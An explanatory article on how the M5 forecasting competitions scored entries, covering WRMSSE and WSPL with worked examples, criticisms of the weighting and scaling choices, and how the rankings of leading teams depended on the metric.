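The M5 accuracy competition ranked teams by the weighted root mean squared scaled error (WRMSSE). For each series, this score compares the forecast's errors with the day-to-day changes in past sales. It averages the results over all series, giving more weight to those that bring in more money. The organisers rejected percentage errors because most of the series had days without sales. They rejected absolute errors because these favour forecasts close to zero, whereas the aim was to forecast average sales.

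### The data and the task

M5 was the fifth in a series of forecasting contests that began with the M-competition of 1982. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) describe its data and rules in *The M5 Accuracy competition*. Walmart supplied the daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten stores, four in California, three in Texas and three in Wisconsin. The products belonged to three categories (foods, hobbies and household goods) and seven departments.

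With one series for each product in each store, the bottom level had 30,490 series. The organisers also added these up by place, by product group and by combinations of the two, which made 12 levels and 42,840 series in all:

| Level | Sales added up by | Number of series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything (company total) | 1 |
| 2 | State | 3 |
| 3 | Store | 10 |
| 4 | Category | 3 |
| 5 | Department | 7 |
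| 6 | State and category | 9 |
| 7 | State and department | 21 |
| 8 | Store and category | 30 |
| 9 | Store and department | 70 |
| 10 | Product | 3,049 |
| 11 | Product and state | 9,147 |
| 12 | Product and store | 30,490 |

According to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page, most of these series were intermittent, and M5 was the first M competition to focus on such series. Scoring so many levels was also unusual. In *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, Ma and Fildes (2021) note that earlier grocery contests on Kaggle, the website that hosted M5, had scored only sales by product and store.

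The sales data covered 1,969 days, from 29 January 2011 to 19 June 2016. In March 2020, teams received the first 1,913 days, along with prices, holidays and the days on which stores accepted food benefits. Until the end of May, they could test forecasts of the next 28 days on a public leaderboard. The organisers then released the sales for those 28 days, and teams had a month to forecast the final 28 days without feedback. Only the final 28 days counted for the prizes.

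Each team submitted daily forecasts only for the bottom level, sales of each product in each store, which came to 853,720 numbers. The organisers summed these to get the forecasts for the other 11 levels, so every entry was coherent. Teams could produce the bottom-level forecasts by any method, such as forecasting the company total first and splitting it among products and stores.

### Scoring one series

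The *root mean squared scaled error*, or RMSSE, is the score for a single series. Number the days from the product's first sale, and let $n$ be the number of training days and $h$ the number of test days, which was 28 in M5. Then

$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}(f_t-y_t)^2}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}(y_{t+1}-y_t)^2}}$$

The numerator is the forecast's mean squared error in the test period. The denominator is the mean squared error in the training period of a naive forecast that repeats the previous day's sales.

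Suppose a slow product has sold 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0 units a day since its first sale, and then sells 0, 1, 0 and 0 units in a four-day test. The score of a forecast of 0.25 units a day takes three steps:

1. The daily changes in past sales are −1, 0, 2, −2, 0, 1 and −1. Their squares add up to 11, and dividing by 7 gives 1.571.
2. The forecast is 0.25 too high on three test days and 0.75 too low on the other. The squared errors add up to 0.75, and dividing by 4 gives 0.1875.
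3. Dividing 0.1875 by 1.571 gives 0.119, and the square root is 0.345.

A forecast of zero has a mean squared error of 0.25 and an RMSSE of 0.399, both higher than for a forecast of 0.25. But the forecast of zero has the lower mean absolute error, at 0.25 compared with 0.375.

The forecast of 0.25 does best here because it happens to equal average sales in the test. The average of the eight past days, 0.5, would have scored 0.399, the same as a forecast of zero, because 0 and 0.5 are equally far from 0.25. With only a few test days, a sensible forecast can get no better an RMSSE than a useless one.

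An RMSSE below 1 also doesn't mean a forecast beat the naive forecast in the test. The product sold nothing on the last training day, so the naive forecast for the test is zero, which scores 0.399. The divisor measures how hard it was to forecast one day ahead in the training period, while the test covers up to 28 days ahead.

Counting from the first sale matters because many M5 products went on sale well after the records began. If the slow product's record started with eight more zeros from before its launch, and the formula included them, the divisor would fall from 1.571 to 0.8 and the same forecast's score would rise from 0.345 to 0.484. Without this rule, the products launched latest would have had the most inflated scores.

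RMSSE has a clear advantage over WAPE for comparing products with steady Poisson sales, because a perfect mean forecast scores about the same however fast the product sells. At a sales rate of $\lambda$, the true mean has an expected squared error of $\lambda$ and the naive forecast has one of $2\lambda$, so over a long test the RMSSE of the mean forecast is close to $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71. The equivalent floor for daily WAPE ranged from 8% to 181% in the earlier examples. At M5's bottom level, Ma and Fildes's best model scored between 0.81 and 0.87 in five test periods, not far above 0.71.

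### Combining 42,840 series

The final score is a weighted sum of the RMSSEs:

$$\text{WRMSSE}=\sum_{i=1}^{42{,}840}w_i\,\text{RMSSE}_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{12}\cdot\frac{D_i}{D}$$

Here $D_i$ is the dollar sales (units times price) of series $i$ in the last 28 training days, and $D$ is the total for all ten stores. The dollar sales at each level add up to $D$, so each of the 12 levels has a total weight of one twelfth.

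The competition's code repository, Mcompetitions' *M5 methods*, has separate weights for the leaderboard phase and the final phase. The 28 days used to weight the final ranking were therefore 25 April to 22 May 2016, just before the test period. Teams had those sales figures and could calculate the weights before they submitted.

A company with two products and two levels is enough to show the whole calculation. The example uses the last four training days in place of the last 28. The slow product costs \$24 and sold one unit in those four days. The other product costs \$2 and sold 9, 11, 10, 12, 8, 10, 11 and 9 units a day in training, then 10, 9, 12 and 9 in the test.

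| Series | Daily forecast | RMSSE | Dollar sales | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow product | 0.25 | 0.345 | \$24 | 12% |
| Fast product | 10 | 0.556 | \$76 | 38% |
| Total | 10.25 | 0.342 | \$100 | 50% |

The WRMSSE is 0.424. If the forecaster predicts zero for the slow product instead, that product's RMSSE rises to 0.399, the total's RMSSE rises to 0.351, and the WRMSSE rises to 0.435. The slow product's forecast affects the score both directly and through the total.

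The slow product sold one unit for every 38 of the fast one, but it has almost a third as much weight because it costs twelve times as much. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting Via Latent Mean Encoding* (2025), which uses WRMSSE as its main metric, describes the weights as proportional to sales volume. If someone took "volume" to mean units, the slow product's share of the weight at its level would fall from 24% to under 3%. Researchers who report a WRMSSE should therefore say how they calculated the weights.

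Because M5 weighted every level equally, the company total counted as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. Levels 1 to 9 contain only 154 of the 42,840 series (0.4%) but had 75% of the weight.

### Why the organisers chose this score

Makridakis and his co-organisers gave separate reasons for scaling the errors, squaring them and weighting them by revenue.

Makridakis and colleagues scaled errors by past changes in sales because percentage errors are undefined when sales are zero and can become very large when sales are close to zero. Relative errors, which divide by the error of a benchmark forecast, are undefined when the benchmark is exactly right. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) is undefined only if sales in the past data never changed from one day to the next after the first sale, and Makridakis and colleagues wrote that they could safely compute it for every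 M5 series.

The M5 organizers squared errors so that the score would reward forecasting the mean instead of the median, which is often zero for a slow seller. For the same reason, *On Forecast Stability* (2023) uses RMSSE for M5 and another retail dataset with intermittent series, although it measures accuracy with scaled absolute errors for two older M datasets.

Squared errors also suit a contest that requires all forecasts to be coherent, because means add up across levels. A team that submitted the true means would have had the right target at all 12 levels.

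The square root in RMSSE weakens this argument a little. When a product sells almost nothing during the test, its errors are small, and a small change in the forecast then changes the square root more. Periods of low sales therefore lower the forecast that scores best on average. For a product with Poisson sales averaging 0.1 units a day, the forecast with the lowest expected RMSSE over 28 days is about a quarter below the true mean. But its expected score is less than 1% better than the true mean's, so the incentive to forecast low is weak, and it is much weaker for products that sell every day.

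The organisers weighted series by dollar sales because they wanted to find methods that were accurate for the series that bring in the most revenue. HKUST's *M5 Forecasting* (2024), a set of course slides on the competition, calls dollar sales "a good and objective proxy" for a series's value to the company. Because M5 wasn't about any particular business decision, the organisers saw no reason to favour one level over another and weighted them equally.

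### How the earlier M competitions scored forecasts

The organisers had changed their scoring several times before M5. The first three competitions reported several measures. M3 had five, including sMAPE, average ranks and the share of series on which one method beat another. These competitions weighted all series and forecast horizons equally when averaging errors.

In 2018, M4 was the first to combine two measures, sMAPE and the *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE), into a single official score, the *overall weighted average* (OWA). MASE divides the mean absolute error by the mean absolute error of a naive forecast in the training data. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) explains that this naive forecast was seasonal, so for monthly data it repeated the value from the same month of the previous year. OWA divides a method's average sMAPE and average MASE by those of Naive 2, a benchmark naive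 forecast with a seasonal adjustment, and takes the mean of the two ratios.

*Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) gives the example of a method with a MASE of 1.63 and an sMAPE of 12.65%, against 1.91 and 13.56% for the benchmark. The ratios are 0.85 and 0.93. Their average, the OWA, is 0.89, which means the method is about 11% more accurate than the benchmark on the two measures together.

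That is easier to explain than a WRMSSE, and it worked for M4, whose 100,000 series were mostly yearly, quarterly and monthly figures from business and economics. It would have been a poor choice for M5, as the slow product shows:

| Metric | Forecast of 0.25 | Forecast of 0 | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSSE | 0.345 | 0.399 | 0.25 |
| MASE | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| WAPE | 150% | 100% | 0 |
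| sMAPE | 180% | 50% | 0 |
| MAPE without zero days | 75% | 100% | 0.25 |

The forecast of zero does better on both halves of the M4 score. If this product were the only series, and the benchmark repeated the last value, which was zero, the OWA would be 1 for the forecast of zero and 2.55 for the forecast of 0.25. Scaling the errors doesn't help by itself, because MASE still uses absolute errors. If the zero days are left out, MAPE is lower for 0.25 than for zero, but it would be 0% for a forecast of 1, which is four times average sales in the test.

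M5 also dropped the equal weighting of series, which would have given the bottom level 71% of the weight and the company total 0.002%.

### A score that is hard to explain

A manager could understand a single RMSSE with some explanation. For the slow product, 0.345 means that the forecast's typical error was about a third of the typical change in sales from one day to the next. WRMSSE averages 42,840 such ratios, each with a different divisor, so the result can't be converted into units or dollars. If a team improves its score from 0.60 to 0.55, a retailer can't tell from these figures how much less stock it would need.

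Hewamalage and colleagues suggest a price-weighted mean absolute error as an alternative, because people could read it directly as an error in dollars. That would be true if the formula in their paper multiplied each unit of error by the product's price, but it multiplies by the series's share of dollar sales instead. This counts volume twice, since products that sell more units also tend to have larger errors in units.

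An error in dollars is easier to explain, but even with the right formula it rewards forecasts of zero for slow sellers, because it is still an absolute error. At \$24 a unit, the forecast of 0.25 for the slow product has an average error of \$9 a day, compared with \$6 for the forecast of zero.

### A scale that depends on old data

The divisor in RMSSE covers the whole history since the first sale, which could be more than five years. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that such divisors can be too close to zero, or can reflect abrupt past changes that are irrelevant to current sales.

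Suppose a product sold an average of 20 units a day for the first half of its history and 2 a day since, with Poisson variation. The average squared daily change is about 40 in the first half and 4 in the second, so the divisor is about 22. A perfect forecast of the current mean has an RMSSE of about 0.30. If the product had always averaged 2 a day, the same forecast would score 0.71.

One unusual day can have a similar effect because the formula squares the changes. If a product like the slow one above once sold 100 units to a single customer, that day alone would nearly triple the product's scale over 1,941 training days. Every later error on the product would count for about a third as much.

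The divisor is the same for all methods, so it doesn't affect which one scores best on a single series, but it does affect how much that series counts in the average. Two products with equal dollar sales have equal official weights, yet a one-unit error can change the WRMSSE much more for one than for the other. Unlike the divisors of MAPE and WAPE, this one is fixed before the test begins, so it gives forecasters no reason to forecast low.

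### A benchmark without weekdays

M5's naive forecast repeats the previous day's sales, so its forecast for Monday is Sunday's sales, even though supermarkets sell more at weekends. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) and *The cost of ensembling* (2025) instead define RMSSE with a seasonal naive forecast, which for daily data can repeat sales from the same weekday a week earlier.

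The difference can be large. Suppose a store sells 100 units on an average weekday and 150 on an average weekend day, with random variation (standard deviation 5 units). The table shows approximate scores for three forecasts with each divisor.

| Forecast | RMSSE, scaled by change from the day before | RMSSE, scaled by change from the same day last week |
|---|---|---|
| Correct average for each weekday | 0.18 | 0.71 |
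| Overall average of 114 every day | 0.84 | 3.27 |
| Last Sunday's sales every day | 1.55 | 6.06 |

With M5's divisor, the second forecast gets a seemingly good score of 0.84, although it misses the weekends completely. The last row shows the naive forecast as it would have worked in M5, where the training data ended on a Sunday. It scores far above 1 because it predicts weekend sales for every weekday.

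The choice of divisor again doesn't change how forecasts rank on any one series, but it changes how much each series counts relative to the others. The weekly divisor would make this store's errors count almost four times as much, but it would make little difference for a slow-selling product with no visible weekly pattern. Weekly patterns are usually clearest in large totals, where most of the random variation has averaged out. M5's simple benchmark therefore gave the upper levels, which had 75% of the official weight, less influence than a weekly one would have.

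### Revenue instead of the cost of errors

Dollar sales are easy to measure but only loosely related to what a forecast error costs. Fresh fish and batteries that each bring in \$1,000 a month have the same weight in WRMSSE, but a store that orders too much fish has to throw the excess away, while it can sell leftover batteries the next month. WRMSSE also penalises a forecast 5 units too high as much as one 5 units too low, although waste and empty shelves rarely cost the same.

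The 28-day window creates another problem for slow and seasonal products. If a store sold none of a product in those four weeks, that product-store series had a weight of zero, even if the product was only out of stock. About 6% of products that sell an average of 0.1 units a day would have no sales in the window by chance alone. A product that sells mainly in June would have had little weight in a test that ran until 19 June.

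A more accurate forecast saves nothing if the store would order the same amount anyway. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, gives the example of a product that sells 3 units a week and comes in packs of 8. A forecast of 4 is more accurate than a forecast of 6, but a store with none in stock will order one pack either way. At a European retailer he worked with, stores could order only 168 of 929 products singly, and the most common pack size was 12. He adds that accuracy matters more during promotions, when stores sell much more than one pack.

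Kolassa also calls the product-store level the most relevant one for restocking stores. M5 gave that level one twelfth of the weight, so a retailer that wanted forecasts mainly for restocking would have needed a different score. Equal weights are easier to defend for a company that also uses the same forecasts for budgets, transport and staffing, but they are still a compromise rather than an estimate of what errors cost at each level.

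Contests can measure costs more directly. *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) lists utility and cost as alternatives to accuracy, and mentions contests that ask for decisions, such as how much safety stock to hold, instead of forecasts. To score M5 this way, the organisers would have needed Walmart's margins, delivery schedules, pack sizes and spoilage rates. The dataset they released had prices but none of these.

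## How did the M5 uncertainty competition score forecasts of a range of outcomes?

The M5 uncertainty competition used the same Walmart data as the accuracy competition, but teams forecast nine quantiles of each day's sales instead of one number. The organisers ranked teams by the weighted scaled pinball loss (WSPL), which penalises errors above and below a quantile unequally, divides the penalty by the typical daily change in past sales, and gives more weight to series with higher dollar sales. The winning entry's WSPL was about 25% lower than the best benchmark's.

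### Nine quantiles and their penalties

Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *The M5 uncertainty competition*, asked teams for nine quantiles, each the level that sales should stay at or below with a given probability. One was the 0.5 quantile, or median, and the other eight were the ends of four central intervals, which leave out the same probability at each end. The 50% interval runs from the 0.25 to the 0.75 quantile, the 67% from 0.165 to 0.835, the 95% from 0.025 to 0.975, and the 99% from 0.005 to 0.995.

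*Pinball loss* is the penalty for one quantile on one day. For probability $u$, forecast $q$ and sales $y$, it is

$$L_u(q,y)=\begin{cases}u\,(y-q)&\text{if }y\ge q\\(1-u)\,(q-y)&\text{if }y<q\end{cases}$$

For the 0.975 quantile, each unit by which sales exceed the forecast adds 0.975 to the pinball loss, and each unit by which they fall short adds 0.025, so a forecast one unit too low has 39 times the loss of a forecast one unit too high. Raising the forecast reduces the expected loss until sales have a 97.5% chance of being at or below it, so the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the quantile itself. For the median, both weights are 0.5, so the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

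If a product's daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5 units, the five lowest quantiles are 0, the next two are 1, and the last two are 2 and 3. The table shows the penalties for forecasting these quantiles, depending on how many units sell that day.

| Quantile | Forecast | 0 sold | 1 sold | 2 sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
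| 0.165 | 0 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 0.835 | 1 | 0.165 | 0 | 0.835 |
| 0.975 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.995 | 3 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Average | | 0.053 | 0.109 | 0.387 |

### From one day to WSPL

The *scaled pinball loss* (SPL) averages these penalties over the $h=28$ test days and divides by the average absolute error of the naive forecast over the $n$ training days:

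$$\text{SPL}(u)=\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}L_u(q_t,y_t)}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}|y_{t+1}-y_t|}$$

The divisor uses absolute changes because pinball loss, unlike the accuracy score, doesn't square the errors. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) specifies that the training days again start at the product's first sale. The final score, as HKUST's slides set it out, averages the SPL over the nine quantiles and then takes a weighted sum over all series:

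$$\text{WSPL}=\sum_{i=1}^{42{,}840}w_i\cdot\frac{1}{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9}\text{SPL}_i(u_j)$$

The weights $w_i$ are the same dollar-sales weights as in the accuracy competition. Some later papers use the name WSPL with other weights. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting*, for example, weights all series equally, so its results aren't comparable with the M5 leaderboard.

The slow product from the accuracy example sold 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0 units in training, an average of 0.5 a day, so the quantiles in the table are a reasonable forecast for it. Its seven daily changes add up to 7 in absolute terms, so the divisor, which is their average, is 1. The product then sold 0, 1, 0 and 0 units in the test. The average penalty is 0.053 on each of the three days without a sale and 0.109 on the day with one, so the SPL is 0.067. Setting all nine quantiles to zero would have given an SPL of 0.125.

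### When a zero median is correct

The organisers had avoided absolute error in the accuracy competition because it rewards a forecast of zero for slow sellers. The median part of WSPL does too, but zero is correct here because the task asks for the median and the product sells nothing on 61% of days. The scores at the higher quantiles show whether the forecaster has accounted for the days when it does sell. Over many days, the correct quantiles for this product have an average pinball loss of 0.107, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of zero at all nine quantiles.

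The penalty for forecasting zero for all nine quantiles is smaller for slower-selling products. At 0.1 units a day, the seven lowest quantiles are zero, and nine zeros score only about 55% worse than the correct forecast.

Zeros also make prediction intervals look too wide. For the product that averages 0.5 units a day, the correct 50% interval runs from 0 to 1 and contains 91% of outcomes. No interval with whole-number limits could contain exactly 50%. Someone who expects half the outcomes to fall inside would wrongly conclude that the interval was too wide. *Beyond Model Ranking* (2026) describes a similar effect in machine-learning forecasts of M5 sales, where low quantiles appeared miscalibrated because of the share of zeros.

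### Why teams had to forecast every series

In the accuracy competition, the organisers added up each team's product-store forecasts to get forecasts for the other levels. They couldn't do this in the uncertainty competition, because adding up quantiles generally doesn't give the quantile of the total. Hu and Kang show that the usual linear adjustments for making forecasts add up also generally can't preserve quantiles other than the median. Teams therefore had to submit nine quantiles for each of 42,840 series on each of 28 days, almost 10.8 million numbers.

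*Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (Nasios and Vogklis, 2023) describes how the third-placed team used its point forecasts as medians and multiplied them by fixed factors to get the other quantiles. For the company total, the factors ran from 0.89 for the lowest quantile to 1.14 for the highest. For a product in one store, they ran from 0.005 to 4.07.

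This works well for large totals, whose mean and median are nearly equal, but badly for slow sellers. If the point forecast is the mean of 0.5, using it as the median makes the expected penalty for that quantile 21% higher than forecasting a median of zero. For product-store series, Nasios and Vogklis gave their factor method only 20% of the weight and based the rest on quantiles of each product's recent sales. They credit these corrections for their prize-winning place.

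In *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*, De Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021) describe an entry that simulated 10,000 possible sales paths for each product in each store. To get the quantiles for a product across several stores, they added up the paths, assuming that sales in different stores were independent. They modelled the larger totals separately.

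### Who won, and by how much

David Lander and Russ Wolfinger won the first prize of \$25,000, according to the University of Nicosia's *M5 conference* page. Their WSPL was 0.154. Nikolay Mamonov of the forecasting company GoodsForecast came second with 0.159, and de Rezende and colleagues came sixth out of 909 with 0.162. Lander and Wolfinger used gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

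The best of the organisers' benchmarks was ARIMA, a standard statistical method that forecasts a series from its own past. The results that de Rezende and colleagues list for each level imply a score of about 0.205 for ARIMA, so the winners' score was 25% lower and the sixth-placed team's was 21% lower. The sixth-placed team's margin varied greatly between levels:

| Series | WSPL of the sixth-placed team | Improvement on ARIMA | Improvement on exponential smoothing |
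|---|---|---|---|
| Company total | 0.081 | 49% | 42% |
| Store | 0.119 | 27% | 30% |
| Store and department | 0.175 | 13% | 15% |
| Product | 0.304 | 6% | 2% |
| Product and state | 0.274 | 8% | 7% |
| Product and store | 0.264 | 13% | 12% |

The team had the best score of all entries for product-store series, yet it barely beat exponential smoothing for products summed over all stores. One reason may be that it assumed that stores were independent. If a product sells well in several stores on the same day, adding up independent paths gives too narrow a range for the total.

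As in the accuracy competition, large totals get smaller scores because the naive forecast in the divisor misses their weekly pattern. The score of 0.081 for the company total therefore doesn't mean that the team predicted it three times as well as product-store sales. For sales with no weekly pattern, even perfect quantiles would score about 0.16 to 0.18, whether the product sold 0.1 or 1,000 units a day.

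The results by quantile show which parts of the range mattered most to the score:

| Quantile | Score of the sixth-placed team | Improvement on ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.020 | 5% |
| 0.025 | 0.056 | 22% |
| 0.165 | 0.201 | 28% |
| 0.25 | 0.256 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.332 | 22% |
| 0.75 | 0.283 | 17% |
| 0.835 | 0.229 | 14% |
| 0.975 | 0.061 | 13% |
| 0.995 | 0.017 | 23% |

Penalties at the five middle quantiles make up 89% of this team's WSPL, and those at the two highest only 5%. This is mostly because of how pinball loss works. Even a perfect forecast of a normal distribution has an expected penalty about 28 times as large at the median as at the 0.995 quantile. Retailers use the high quantiles to set safety stock, but halving the team's penalties at the top two would have improved its WSPL by less than 3%, to about 0.158. The leading scores were so close that this would have been enough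 for second place, but not for first.

A company that needs only high quantiles could therefore prefer a method other than the winner. *Product sales probabilistic forecasting*, which compares methods on M5 data, recommends choosing a method according to the quantile of interest. *Evaluating quantile forecasts in the M5 uncertainty competition* (Chen, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) compares the entries' performance at each level and quantile with theoretical predictions.

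### Were the benchmarks too weak?

Kolassa objected that the organisers' benchmarks assumed normally distributed errors, which makes no sense for small counts. For a product with Poisson sales averaging 0.5 a day, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a 0.025 quantile of about −0.9 units. He reran the comparison with benchmarks designed for counts, including one that used the quantiles of each product's past sales on the same weekday.

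That simple benchmark scored 0.310 for product-store series, while the best entry scored 0.264, which is 15% lower. The benchmark did better than Kolassa's fitted Poisson distribution (0.360) but slightly worse than the ARIMA benchmark, even though ARIMA's assumptions are unsuitable. Kolassa suggested that following changes in sales over time may matter more than choosing a distribution for counts. He concluded that the competition's findings also hold against the count benchmarks.

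He was less convinced that better quantiles would save retailers much, because of the pack sizes described earlier. In his benchmarks, between 73% and 90% of the 97.5% quantiles were at most 6 units, half the most common pack size at the retailer he worked with.

### Too many zeros for the usual models

Ziel (2021) argues in *M5 Competition Uncertainty* that most popular methods in the competition were badly suited to the data. Nearly all M5 product-store series are *overdispersed*, meaning their sales have a variance larger than the mean. The two are equal in a Poisson distribution. Series with the same mean but more variance usually have more days without sales and more days with high sales.

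The *negative binomial* distribution allows for this because it has a separate parameter for the variance. The table compares it with a Poisson distribution for a product that averages 0.5 units a day.

| | Poisson | Negative binomial, variance three times the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Days with no sales | 61% | 76% |
| 0.75 quantile | 1 | 0 |
| 0.975 quantile | 2 | 4 |
| 0.995 quantile | 3 | 7 |

Many teams trained gradient-boosted trees with a Poisson objective, which has no separate setting for the variance. Others, including the third-placed team, used the Tweedie distribution, which allows extra variance but keeps the dispersion setting the same for all products and days. Ziel considers that unrealistic. He found only one team, placed seventh, that reported using a *zero-inflated* distribution, which makes zero sales more probable.

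Ziel then fitted fairly simple linear models to the product-store series with seven different count distributions. The negative binomial version had an average pinball loss 8.4% lower than ARIMA's. When he chose the best-fitting distribution for each group of similar products, the improvement rose to 10.5%, close to the roughly 12% that the best M5 entries achieved at this level. His models did not use prices or holidays.

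But the Poisson version was already 8.1% better than ARIMA, so allowing for overdispersion added only 0.3 percentage points. Zero inflation seemed important for only about 6% of items. The gain from overdispersion may be small partly because a model with a changing average already accounts for some of the excess variance. The score is also not very sensitive to errors in the tails. In the example above, using the Poisson quantiles for the overdispersed product raises the expected pinball loss by only 8%. A shop that relied on those quantiles and stocked three units a day would run short on 3.4% of days, although it had aimed for at most 0.5%.

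Januschowski, Wang and Torkkola also show in *Forecasting with trees* that the limits of tree-based methods can be overcome. In preliminary experiments, they used a general technique to turn the accuracy competition's winning model into a highly competitive entry for the uncertainty competition.

### What nine quantiles leave out

Makridakis and colleagues write that the nine quantiles "can sufficiently describe the complete distributions of future sales", which is doubtful for slow sellers. Products with Poisson sales averaging 0.35 and 0.6 units a day have the same nine quantiles, but over four weeks the first sells about 10 units and the second about 17. A buyer who received only the quantiles couldn't tell which product needed the larger order.

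The entries also gave no forecasts between the 0.835 and 0.975 quantiles, so a retailer that wants enough stock for 95% of days would have to guess a level between the two. Researchers who want to score the entries as full distributions must fill in the same kind of gap. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) converted the quantiles of the top 50 entries into complete distributions and ranked them by two other scores. The logarithmic score, based on the probability given to the actual outcome, favoured entries with wide distributions. The continuous ranked probability score, which in effect averages pinball loss over all quantiles, favoured narrow ones.

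Daily quantiles also don't show how sales on different days are related. Suppose a store restocks the 0.5-a-day product once a week and wants enough stock for 97.5% of weeks. Adding up seven daily quantiles of 2 gives 14 units, but 8 are enough if the days are independent. If high-sales days tend to follow each other, the store needs more than 8, and the daily quantiles don't show how many more. The simulated paths of de Rezende and colleagues could have been used to estimate this, because each covers all 28 days, but entrants were asked only for each day's quantiles.

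M5 tested the dependence between products indirectly, by requiring quantiles for departments, stores and other totals. A team that ignored that products tend to sell well on the same days would have forecast too narrow a range for those totals. But the entries give no range for a combination outside the 12 levels, such as the 40 products that share a delivery lorry.

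## How far did the M5 ranking depend on the way it was scored?

The order of the leading teams in the M5 accuracy competition depended heavily on the scoring. About 94% of the winner's advantage over the best benchmark came from 154 of the 42,840 series. The runner-up would have placed 47th among the top 50 teams if they had been ordered by average rank over all series. The order also depended on which month was used for testing. The broader finding that methods built on decision trees beat standard statistical ones depends much less on the scoring or the test month.

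### Results by level

YeonJun Im, an undergraduate at a South Korean university, won with a WRMSSE of 0.520. Im trained 220 models made of gradient-boosted trees and averaged six of them for each series. The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks scored 0.671. It applied exponential smoothing to each product-store series and added up the results. Makridakis and colleagues give the scores at every level:

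| Level | Best benchmark | Winner | Runner-up | Best of the top 50 (final place) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Company total | 0.426 | 0.199 | 0.186 | 0.162 (28th) |
| 2. State | 0.514 | 0.310 | 0.294 | 0.294 (2nd) |
| 3. Store | 0.580 | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.400 (1st) |
| 4. Category | 0.478 | 0.277 | 0.246 | 0.246 (2nd) |
| 5. Department | 0.557 | 0.365 | 0.349 | 0.349 (2nd) |
| 6. State and category | 0.577 | 0.390 | 0.381 | 0.381 (2nd) |
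| 7. State and department | 0.654 | 0.474 | 0.481 | 0.474 (1st) |
| 8. Store and category | 0.643 | 0.480 | 0.497 | 0.480 (1st) |
| 9. Store and department | 0.728 | 0.573 | 0.594 | 0.573 (1st) |
| 10. Product | 1.012 | 0.966 | 1.023 | 0.950 (3rd) |
| 11. Product and state | 0.969 | 0.929 | 0.964 | 0.917 (3rd) |
| 12. Product and store | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.875 (6th) |
| All levels | 0.671 | 0.520 | 0.528 | 0.520 (1st) |

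The winner beat the benchmark by 53% for the company total but by only 3% for product-store series. The winner's error was lower by a total of 1.689 across levels 1 to 9 and 0.117 across levels 10 to 12. Since all 12 levels have equal weight, the first nine account for 94% of the winner's margin.

Those nine levels had 75% of the official weight, but they influenced the ranking even more than that because the methods' scores differed most there. Among the top 50 teams, scores ranged from 0.162 to 0.359 for the company total, but only from 0.875 to 0.912 for product-store series.

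If only product-store series had counted, the sixth-placed team would have won, the 48th-placed team would have come sixth, and Im would have come 11th. The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, would have come 48th with a score of 0.907, slightly worse than the 0.905 scored by a benchmark that averaged two exponential smoothing forecasts. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos later concluded in *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition* (2022) that simple statistical methods may still be competitive for very detailed data.

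### Mean ranks over all series

The organisers also ranked the top 50 teams and the benchmark on each series by RMSSE and averaged the ranks. The winner had the 13th-best mean rank among the teams, and the runner-up had the 47th. The teams in third, fourth and fifth place came 6th, 17th and 29th. Nine of the 50 teams, including the runner-up, had a worse mean rank than the benchmark. In M4, by contrast, the five most accurate methods were also the top five by mean rank.

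Makridakis and colleagues say the difference arose because the teams were trying to score well on WRMSSE, which gives more weight to expensive and fast-moving products. The winners therefore concentrated on those products and did less well on the rest.

That probably explains only a small part of the winner's result. WRMSSE already weights products by revenue within each level, and Im's entry came 13th, 12th and 11th on levels 10, 11 and 12. It also came 13th when all series counted equally, a ranking that mainly measures product-level forecasts because almost all series are at those three levels. The revenue weights within those levels therefore hardly helped it, while the weight on large totals helped much more. Fast-moving products may still have mattered indirectly, because they make up most of the totals.

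In his M5 commentary, Kolassa adds that the runner-up's mean rank was poor partly because its forecasts were all whole numbers in the file he analysed. Whole numbers are poor forecasts for products that sell 0.5 units a day, but their total can still be excellent if a team forecasts 1 for half of these products and 0 for the other half.

Kolassa found that the winner had a lower squared error than the benchmark on 58.5% of series, and the runner-up on 6.7%. The benchmark beat all five prize-winning entries on 19.3%. The 6.7% is hard to reconcile with the organisers' chart, in which all 51 mean ranks lie between about 22 and 30, because a method that lost to the benchmark on 93% of series should rank much further behind it. Both results could be right if someone had rounded the forecasts after the competition.

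### Would other products have given the same ranking?

Some disagreement between scores is harmless because they measure different things. A single score that gives different rankings on similar data is more worrying. Hewamalage and colleagues measured this consistency, called rank stability, in their study of the M5 evaluation, as Armstrong and Collopy had done for older data.

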